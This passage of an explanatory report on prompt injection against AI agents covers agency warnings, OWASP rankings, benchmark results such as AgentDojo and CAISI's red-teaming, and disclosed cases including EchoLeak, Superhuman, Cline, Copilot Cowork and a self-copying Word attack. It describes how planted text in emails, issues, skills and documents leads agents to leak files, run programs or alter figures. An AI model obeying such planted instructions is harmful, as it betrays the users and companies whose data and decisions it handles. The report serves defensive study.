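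BSI knew of no "reliable and sustainably secure mitigation that does not also significantly limit functionality". For the invoice agent described earlier, three measures would reduce the risk, but each would remove part of the reason for buying it. Excluding insecure sources would stop the agent from reading suppliers' emails, which is its job. Requiring approval would keep a clerk busy checking payments. Limiting the agent to reversible steps would mean that somebody else had to release the money.

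BSI's advice anticipates the adoption problem, because prompt injection can deter a company from using agents even if nobody attacks it. A firm that follows the advice may find that the safe version of an agent saves too little work to be worth having, and this loss would not appear in a count of incidents. However, BSI had not studied companies' purchasing decisions and did not estimate how much functionality a typical business would lose. An agent that drafts summaries for an employee might lose very little.

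BSI also saw a weakness in human approval, separate from Willison's point about tired users. A manipulated chatbot may be able to argue credibly that the user should authorise a malicious action, so the user relies on an explanation that the attacker has influenced.

### The British warning of 30 August

Six weeks later the NCSC compared LLMs to beta software, which its makers are still testing. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology" and that there were "no surefire mitigations" yet. David C took a firmer view in the December 2025 post on SQL injection.

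The 2023 post described a hypothetical bank that gives account holders an LLM assistant. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions planted in the payment reference. When the customer later asks whether spending is up this month, the assistant reads the transactions, follows the planted instructions and sends the customer's money to the attacker. The danger came from letting an assistant that answers questions about spending also move money.

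David C advised organisations to design each system so that they would be happy with the worst outcome its permissions allowed. He said they might not let a beta product make transactions on a customer's behalf, and should be similarly cautious with an LLM. A bank following this advice would not yet let its assistant make transactions, the feature that would make it an agent.

The bank example was hypothetical, but David C reported that early developers of LLM products had already seen attempted prompt injections. In a companion post, the NCSC described prompt injection as one of the most widely reported security weaknesses of LLMs at the time.

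### What the doubters held

When Willison raised prompt injection in conversation, people often questioned how much of a problem it was. He agreed with them about applications that show their output only to the person who typed the input. Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack*, a report on the NCSC's warning, likewise described the chance of harm from chatbots operating on their own as "pretty low". These views were consistent with the warnings from BSI and the NCSC, which also said that the harm depended on what the model could access.

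The view that the danger was theoretical was more persuasive. Neither agency named a company that had lost money or data. BSI's examples were proofs of concept, the NCSC's bank example was hypothetical, and the best-known successful attacks on live products were jokes such as Narayanan's cows. Few businesses in mid-2023 had given an LLM enough access to make a serious attack worthwhile.

Greshake and colleagues had tried to answer this objection. They contrasted their attacks with more distant worries about AI systems seeking power, and argued that theirs were practical with existing technology, gave attackers an incentive and might cause immediate harm. Their experiments support the claim about technology. The claim about incentives was a prediction that depended on companies continuing to connect models to valuable data and tools. The doubters described the present fairly, but the warnings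 were mostly about what would happen if companies kept making those connections.

Such doubts persisted after assistants gained more access. Nassi, Cohen and Yair studied attacks on assistants powered by Google's Gemini models in 2025 and wrote that people still often saw the risk as low.

### OWASP's ranking, then and now

Security practitioners had meanwhile put prompt injection at the top of their list of vulnerabilities in LLM applications. The list came from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose "Top 10" lists help developers decide which flaws to deal with first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Steve Wilson of Contrast Security wrote the first draft over a weekend in spring 2023 because he found no comprehensive resource on these vulnerabilities. More than 100 active contributors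 then helped to develop it.

OWASP's July draft ranked prompt injection first, and BSI cited that draft in its warning. OWASP (2023) kept it first in version 1.0, published on 1 August, and defined it to cover both direct attacks and indirect ones through external sources. The ranking reflected what a large group of specialists thought most important, at a time when there were few incidents to count.

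OWASP (2026) also examined incident data for the edition it released in early August 2026. Cyber Security News reports that the team collected 7,714 AI-related incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The team gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and the incidents about 25%. Prompt injection ranked first again, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone.

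OWASP says that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if databases listed a successful injection under the data leak it caused. Victims may also fail to notice, which is plausible for an attack that leaves ordinary-looking records. Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's ranking is therefore good evidence of what security specialists worry about, but weak evidence of how often companies suffer harm.

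The incident data gave more support to a related entry, "excessive agency", which means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. It rose from sixth place to third. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident data agree most clearly. He advises companies to limit in advance what a manipulated agent can reach, much as BSI recommended in 2023.

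## Controlled tests of how often agents obey planted instructions

Incident counts depend on who attacks and on whether anyone notices and reports the attack. Controlled tests avoid these problems because researchers plant the instructions themselves and can check whether the agent followed them. Greshake and colleagues left such measurements for later work, and many other researchers have since made them. Their figures for how often agents obeyed range from 0% to more than 80%, partly because models have improved and partly because the tests measure different things.

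### How a test works

In these tests, researchers give an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising a set of documents, and plant an instruction in something it will read along the way. They also need a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, this rule is usually a program that inspects the agent's tool calls or the state of the simulated environment afterwards. Some tests add a second LLM to judge what a program can't check.

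The measured success rate depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a test with 20 scenarios, in which an attack succeeded only if a particular string appeared in a tool call that performed an action. If the agent merely repeated the string in its answer to the user, the attack counted as a failure. A looser rule would have given a higher success rate from the same runs.

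An agent that carries out the planted instruction in 3 of 20 scenarios has an attack success rate of 15%. Careful testers also record how often the agent completes its legitimate task, because an agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of 0%.

These rates cover only attempts in which somebody planted an attack, so a rate of 15% doesn't mean that 15% of a company's incoming emails will redirect its agent, or that 15% of companies will suffer an attack.

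### AgentDojo and the NIST experiments

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich published AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. They included Florian Tramèr, who had predicted a security disaster the year before. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested a single answer or a single tool call, according to *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026). AgentDojo let an agent work through several steps in one of four simulated environments (an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank) and scored the user's task and the attacker's task separately.

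NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test an AI agent in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting these attacks. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI then organised a red team, testers who play the attacker, with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed new attacks tailored to this model on a random sample of tasks from the workspace environment, then tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

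Both measurements used the same model. A company that had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

CAISI also added more dangerous goals for the attacker, including running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. Across five goals of varying severity, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could open the way to many other attacks. It copied the user's files less often, but CAISI argued that companies should still take this risk seriously because of the damage a single success would do.

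LLM output varies from run to run, so an attacker who fails once may later succeed with the same text. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The rise from 57% to an average of 80% is smaller than independent tries would produce. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% average suggests that attacks failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others. Repeating one scenario therefore gives less information than trying a new one, which matters when interpreting later tests that report no successes.

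Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old and several generations behind, so the 81% rate is not an estimate for current agents. The increase from 11% to 81% is still relevant because many published rates come from attacks that the testers did not adapt to the model.

### False facts in place of commands

AgentDojo's attacks are designed to make the agent do a different task. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark, built at Amazon, in which the attacker corrupts the task the agent is already doing. In one case, an agent has to settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item. The user tells it to take the refund amount from the order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99, and an agent that uses that figure refunds too much.

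Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an injection attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, whether or not it is worded as an instruction. For example, a buyer may describe the damage but not set the refund. The researchers classify a lie about the damage as misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that claim and the agent would normally need independent evidence to catch the lie.

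This definition is wider than the usual one. It would count some ordinary invoice fraud as prompt injection, for example when a supplier's email states false bank details and the user has told the agent to use those on file. The wider definition seems reasonable for a company that wants to know whether its agent will pay the wrong account, but it means the benchmark's rates are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's.

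The benchmark has 90 cases, in which the agent works as a company's internal assistant, maintains an open-source software project or settles marketplace disputes. The researchers wrote 1,343 planted texts, with several for each case that aimed at the same harmful outcome by giving the agent different false beliefs. Some are worded as instructions, especially those that misstate the agent's goal. The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, ranging from 11.1% for Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek. These averages include an additional text for each case, which combined several false beliefs.

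They then added defences. One removes suspicious passages from the material before the agent reads it. Its effect depended heavily on the subject of the planted text.

| What the planted text misstated | Success with no defence | Success with suspicious text removed |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Which actions are available | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| What an action will lead to | 13.7% | 2.7% |
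| What an observed value means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state of affairs | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The defence worked well against attempts to change the agent's goal, which most earlier benchmarks used. It was much weaker against false statements of fact, probably because these look like the ordinary data the agent needs. The difference remained when the researchers reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect.

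Restricting which tools the agent may call lowered the average rate only slightly, to 15.4%. This doesn't block the refund attack, for example, because the agent needs the refund tool and the attack changes only the amount. Another defence, CaMeL, tracks where each value came from and accepts important ones only from trusted sources. It cut the rate to 1.3%, but the agents then completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without any defence.

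The models were better at spotting attempts to change their goals than at spotting false facts. When Sonnet 4.5 resisted an attempt to change its goal, it explicitly identified the manipulation 69.2% of the time. Both Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 did so least often when the text misstated a fact or the meaning of a value.

The test makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice, because the agent always faces the decision that the planted text concerns, which a real supplier or buyer could not guarantee. But it also helps the agent, because each request either settles the decision or names the record that does, and busy employees may be less precise. Anthropic had released newer generations of Claude by the time the benchmark appeared, so current models may well do better.

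Attacks are even harder to tell apart from tasks when the attacker writes the task. Coding agents often take their assignments from issues, which are posts describing a bug to fix or a feature to add. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by Singh, Yang and Chen, who made 4,176 runs on three commercial coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop). In the test, 66.5% of malicious issues got past every guardrail. That rate is very high for such recent products, but the agents had been given the malicious text as their assignment, so they couldn't ignore the instructions in an issue and still do their job.

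### Six thousand emails to one agent

A public challenge somewhat like the invoice problem had a much more encouraging result. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, posted the address on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and challenged people to make the agent reveal the contents of a file of secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions, which he described as "nothing fancy" in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026).

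Within three days, about 1,600 people had sent 4,000 emails. They posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and tried several languages. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about the challenge in June, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, and none had got the secret. This is good evidence that simple attacks like the ones that took over the Remoteli.io bot in 2022 no longer work reliably against a strong model.

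This test is weaker evidence about a business mailbox. Irarrázaval noted that most people made one-off attempts instead of holding a conversation, and that each reply could have taught an attacker something. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that resembled earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An agent that receives one malicious invoice among hundreds of genuine ones has much less evidence of an attack.

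The job was also easier to do safely, because the agent could do all its work while obeying its instructions never to run commands or reveal credentials in response to an email. An invoice agent, by contrast, has to act on what suppliers write.

Microsoft had set up an earlier contest to encourage more persistent attackers. *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge* (2025) describes levels that each had a scenario, a model and a defence. One of the defences combined all the others. Teams competed for a share of $10,000 and earned extra points for solving levels that few others had solved. Unlike a single shared mailbox, this design rewards attackers for studying one defence at a time.

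Opus 4.6, which withstood 6,000 emails, was far less secure when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reported from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests, that a single attempt to hijack it in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Because results vary this much between settings, a company needs results for the kind of agent it plans to use.

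### No successes in 720 attempts

The strongest favourable result concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many users. Previously, Claude Code asked the user to approve risky actions. In auto mode, one automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous, and another scans the material the agent retrieves for planted instructions.

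Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

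Each model faced 720 attempts, so the three Claude models faced 2,160 between them. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether 720 is the number per model or the total for all three, but the published percentages fit only the first reading. Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with an automatic reviewer. Those rates correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts. If each model had faced only 240 attempts, no whole number of successes would give 19.03%.

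Without auto mode or other added safeguards, the average success rate against the Claude models was 0.09%, which matches two successes in 2,160. Auto mode could therefore have stopped only about two attacks in this test, too few to show that it made a difference. Most of the resistance must have come from the models. The automatic reviewer in Codex had a much clearer effect because far more attacks succeeded without it.

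Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were new to all the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to those models or to auto mode. CAISI's 11% came from similarly unadapted attacks. The test also left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions, so it may understate the protection some users have. Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the comparison.

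An Anthropic employee wrote on Twitter that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026), who coined the term "lethal trifecta", replied on his blog that he would love this to be true but wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four out of five runs. The researcher described these as small samples.

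The companies' own tests of later models show similar progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, which reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18. OpenAI stopped reporting two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

OpenAI's internal test used attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training. A model may resist the attacker it trained against better than it resists others, so the 0.21% figure may be optimistic. The security company Gray Swan also tested the model for OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Anthropic reports results for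 coding, computer use and browser use separately, which is sensible because those results differed widely for Opus 4.6.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the *p* at which this chance is 5%, because a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one success. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

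If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.42%. But Trajectory Labs ran only 72 different scenarios, and CAISI's results suggest that a scenario that fails once is more likely to fail again. If only the scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 4.2%. The right bound for attacks of this kind probably lies between the two, and the true rate may be far below either.

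Small rates matter more when an agent reads many hostile messages. If each message has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, including OpenAI's 0.21% and the two bounds for Claude Code.

| Success rate per hostile message | At least one success in 100 | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
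|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.21% | 19% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.42% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 4.2% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These rates are per hostile message. At a rate of 0.1%, a small manufacturer whose invoice agent receives ten hostile emails a year has about a 1% annual chance of a successful attack. It might reasonably accept that risk, particularly if a clerk still releases the money. The provider of an email assistant with millions of users has to handle far more hostile messages, so even a very low rate would produce a steady stream of victims.

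The calculation also assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently. A thousand copies of one ineffective email will probably all fail, so the table overstates the danger from simple mass mailings. It also understates the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure. Willison raised this concern in 2022 about defences that work 99% of the time.

### What fixed tests miss

A fixed set of attacks can prove that an agent is vulnerable, since one success is enough. It also lets a developer compare two versions of a product under the same conditions, or check that an update hasn't undone earlier improvements. If testers change only one thing at a time, they can find out what makes an attack work. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) describes a study of 14 models that isolated single variables in this way and also adapted its attacks.

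Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks cannot show that it is safe from an attacker who is free to try something else. *AutoPI* explains that such a test measures robustness to a "frozen distribution" of attacks, and that an adaptive attacker has no reason to stay within it. Likewise, an upper bound such as 0.42% applies only to new attacks drawn from the same population as the 720, and an attacker who studies the defence is choosing from a different one.

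The role-confusion study offers an explanation for why good scores can fall sharply. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a planted instruction. It may identify the text as tool output, which has no authority, and this should protect it however the attacker words the instruction. Or it may match the text to a kind of attack seen in training, which protects it only until someone invents a new kind. A fixed test made of familiar attacks gives the same score in both cases.

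Researchers gave an agent a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets, and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file to an outside server. A standard planted command succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except one small open model, where it succeeded 26% of the time. A new kind of attack, designed to make the model mistake the source of the text, succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time on all the models.

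They tested these attacks on OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5, among others, as well as on open models, so the weakness was not confined to small systems. OpenAI has since released stronger models and trained them against automated attackers, which may have made this particular attack much less effective. Ye and colleagues would expect other attacks to replace it. They call defence without real recognition of roles "a perpetual whack-a-mole game". Schneier (2026) passed this conclusion on to his readers in June, in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*. One reader objected that even completely rebuilt models would not recognise roles infallibly, since people have never come close to doing so either, and criminals profit from their mistakes. Recognising roles might also not be enough in the refund case, because an agent may know that the buyer wrote the evidence and still accept the claim.

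Adaptive tests avoid the main weakness of fixed ones, but their results are harder to compare because each depends on the attacker's skill, budget and previous practice. In a test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan attacked the Beam model with Shade, an automated attacker it had trained on many strategies, including some from real attacks. In 85 recorded agent sessions, Shade planted instructions in places an outsider could plausibly have reached. The report advises caution in comparing models by their scores, because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models and because replaying a session recorded with one model can make another behave oddly. A low score for a model Shade has not trained against could mean that the model is robust or that Shade has not yet learned how to attack it.

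## Disclosed cases in company systems

A test in a simulated environment does not show whether the same attack would work against a product companies use, with the vendor's safeguards switched on. A case report can show this for one product. Researchers demonstrated all five attacks in the table. In the Cline case, a real attacker also published an unauthorised release.

| Case and date published | What the system read | What it could reach | What left or changed | Who did it | Fix |
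|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | An email from outside the company | The user's mail, files and chats | Any data Copilot had in front of it could leave | Researchers | Microsoft fixed it after about five months |
| Superhuman email assistant (January 2026) | An unopened email | The user's inbox | Parts of more than 40 emails | Researchers | Superhuman switched off the features within three days, then patched them |
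| Cline issue-sorting workflow (February 2026) | The title of an issue that anyone could post | A command line and, indirectly, the credentials for publishing releases | A release that installed an extra program on users' machines | A researcher, then a real attacker | Cline removed the workflow but missed one credential |
| Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | A file of instructions found online | Nearly everything the user could open in Microsoft 365 | Links for downloading the user's files | Researchers | None at publication; administrators could restrict downloads |
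| Copilot for Word (July 2026) | A shared Word document | The document in progress and the user's stored files | Halved financial figures, and a copy of the planted text | A researcher | Microsoft made two fixes, and the researcher got past both |

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant emails, documents and Teams chats and passing them to an LLM. Only people inside the company can query it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email.

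*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Aim Security extracted data from Copilot. They sent an email with planted instructions and waited for the user to ask Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover. Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions, putting sensitive data from its context into a web address. The user's browser sent the data out by contacting that address automatically while displaying the answer. The data could include the chat history and any file Copilot had fetched.

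The attack was zero-click, although the user had to ask Copilot something. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's more technical account, it retrieves the email in response to a question.

The attack got past all of Microsoft's safeguards, which included a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes links to outside sites, a limit on which sites the browser may load images from, and Copilot's source citations. The planted text was hard for the classifier to detect because it could pass for instructions to the human recipient, which are common in business email. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, distinguishes the zero-click version from an earlier one that required the user to click a link. Training staff not to click on links would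 have stopped only the earlier version. Ravia knew of no setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the final attack.

This is the confused deputy again, in a form that Ravia calls a "scope violation".

Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found more problems in May, and had finished by the time Aim published on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. One reason was that the problem was new, so it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

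The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, which also reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak has no known victims, so the "real-world" label that some accounts give the exploit applies only to the product it affected. It comes close to fulfilling the 2023 forecast that email assistants would leak data with no human involved, but no data is known to have been stolen.

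### Superhuman and the lists of approved sites

PromptArmor, which monitors the risks of AI products for business buyers, found a similar leak in the email program Superhuman. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a test in which a user asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail. One unopened message contained planted instructions. The assistant put text from the other messages into a web address, and the browser sent it to an online form the researchers controlled. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The researchers could also extract the full text of several emails at once, including financial, legal and medical information.

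A list of approved sites protects data only if outsiders can't collect data through any site on it. Superhuman limited which sites the browser could contact, but its list included a Google address where anyone can create a form. EchoLeak had likewise sent data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot's web page was allowed to contact. In January 2026 PromptArmor found the same weakness in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Willison explains that Cowork could contact only approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own file service, so a planted instruction could make Cowork upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.

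Lists of approved commands have the same problem. Snowflake's Cortex agent, which works with a company's databases, ran certain commands without asking for approval because Snowflake considered them safe. PromptArmor reported in March 2026 that text planted in the description of a code project could make the agent run malware through one of those commands. Snowflake has fixed the flaw.

PromptArmor also compared related products from Superhuman's owner. An assistant in Grammarly's document editor had a similar flaw, but it seemed to process only the open document and the user's questions, so it would rarely handle private data and a stranger's text together. The agent Superhuman Go had much the same flaw, but its access to web pages, email and payment services made the flaw more dangerous. When a user asked it about a page of customer reviews, planted text on the page made it leak financial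 figures from an email.

PromptArmor reported the first vulnerabilities on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman replied the same day, switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. PromptArmor reported more problems in January, and the two companies disclosed the vulnerabilities on 12 January, after further patches. Superhuman's response was far quicker than the EchoLeak repair, partly because the company was willing to switch off the features temporarily.

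### Cline and a real attacker

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 it set up an automated workflow to sort issues posted on its GitHub page. Whenever someone opened an issue, Claude analysed it and could run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) while doing so. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

The sorting workflow's formal permissions let it read the code and write on issues, but not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with another workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who could run commands in the sorting workflow could leave altered files in that storage, wait for the publishing workflow to load them, and steal its credentials. With those credentials, the attacker could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones. A security review of the sorting workflow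 alone could easily have missed this danger.

In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes testing the first step on his own copy of the project. Claude ran his program in every attempt. Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, then contacted Cline several more times by email and direct message without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

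Cline then tried to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry through which developers install its command-line tool. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the npm credential that Cline had failed to delete to publish an unauthorised version of the tool.

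That version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI assistant, on the machines of people who hadn't asked for it. Cline replaced the version about eight hours later. The tool's own code was unchanged, and Cline says nobody took user data. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, reports the same, based on Cline's account.

The attacker very likely got in by prompt injection, though this is not proven. Cline blames the sorting workflow in its post-mortem. Khan calls it the most obvious route, but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. He found signs of tampering in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, before he published, so somebody had probably found a way in independently. Aikido Security had already publicly described this type of misconfiguration.

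Several ordinary mistakes made the attack possible. Cline left a security report unanswered for more than five weeks. When it revoked its credentials, it checked the result on a management page that didn't list the one still active. Cline has since changed how it handles security reports and revokes credentials. It has also dropped the AI sorting workflow, and says any future version will be read-only, with no shell access. The attacker did little damage but could have published malware.

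### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out office tasks with the user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email. In May 2026, however, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that the agent could send emails and Teams messages to its own user without asking, and that the user had no setting to change this.

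A message from a user's own assistant can leak data when the user opens it, because their software may fetch an image from an outside server and include data in the request. In the test, the request carried links that let anyone holding them download the user's files. The approval rule was based only on who would receive the message, so it didn't account for what would happen when they opened it.

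The planted text took up five of the 81 lines in a skill, a file of instructions that an agent follows to do a particular task. The attack succeeded in all five trials, but five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. An attack that works only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

A skill is also a good place for an attacker to plant text, because the user has installed it for the agent to follow. PromptArmor says the text could equally arrive in web pages or other sources. It may be able to, but a model may well follow planted text less often when it comes from a stranger's web page than from a file its user has told it to use.

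Using a more capable model didn't stop the attack. PromptArmor first let the product choose between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then repeated the attack with Opus 4.7 alone, which exposed more documents because it searched more thoroughly for recent ones. Users can also schedule a task to run regularly, so the theft could recur with nobody watching.

PromptArmor published this as a risk in the product's design rather than a single bug. It advised administrators to limit what users, and therefore the agent, could open. Administrators could also block file downloads, but employees could not then open the affected files in desktop Word or Excel. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026), a later PromptArmor report, described a separate flaw in the barrier meant to keep the agent's code off the internet. Microsoft learned of this flaw on 24 June and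 confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it.

### Instructions that copy themselves in Word

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed in July 2026 that a Word document could pass planted instructions on to other documents through Copilot. The instructions were invisible to readers, but Copilot discards formatting before it reads a document, so the model received them as ordinary text. When a user drafted a report from the document, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the instructions into the new file. The new file could then do the same to the next report, even after someone had deleted the original. Copilot could also find an infected file on its own when it searched the user's OneDrive storage, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

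Greshake and colleagues demonstrated self-copying instructions in a mock-up in 2023, and Måløy later did so in a widely used office product. This "worm" spreads more slowly than the name may suggest. Computer worms typically spread from machine to machine by themselves, but here someone has to draft or edit with Copilot using an infected file at each step, as The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) reports that opening or sharing the file alone was not shown to trigger anything, and that there was no public evidence of attacks on real organisations.

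Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. In early April Microsoft released a new editing feature that blocked his original wording, but a reworded version worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By the next day Måløy had succeeded again, this time on GPT-5.6. He published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after his report, but withheld the exact text. In his view, no comprehensive mitigation existed at that point (CyberInsider, 2026).

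The fixes for EchoLeak and Superhuman could block the route by which data left, whatever the planted text contained. The Word attack has no such route to block, because it doesn't require anything to leave the company. It works by changing the text of a document, which is what users want Copilot to do. Microsoft therefore had to try to stop the model from following the planted text, which is much harder to guarantee. A company that cut off every outside connection could still base a decision on a falsified report.

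Microsoft says it blocks malicious instructions at several points, and advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review Copilot's output. Måløy gives similar advice. A reviewer would have to compare every figure with the source to notice the change, which uses up some of the time Copilot saves.

Måløy had already found two other problems with Copilot that year. A malicious web page could make it save a false memory, which persisted across the user's sessions until someone deleted it. This is close to the persistence that Greshake and colleagues had forecast. In Outlook, text planted in an outside email could change meeting times in a daily summary, add internal material to a reply, or make Copilot report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. The security company Permiso also found that an email could put a convincing false security alert into Copilot's summary. Copilot behaved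 differently in Outlook and Teams, so a test result from one part of Microsoft 365 may not hold for another.

### The Binance theft and what counts as a case

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's AI tools played a part. If this was prompt injection, it would be by far the most expensive case on record.

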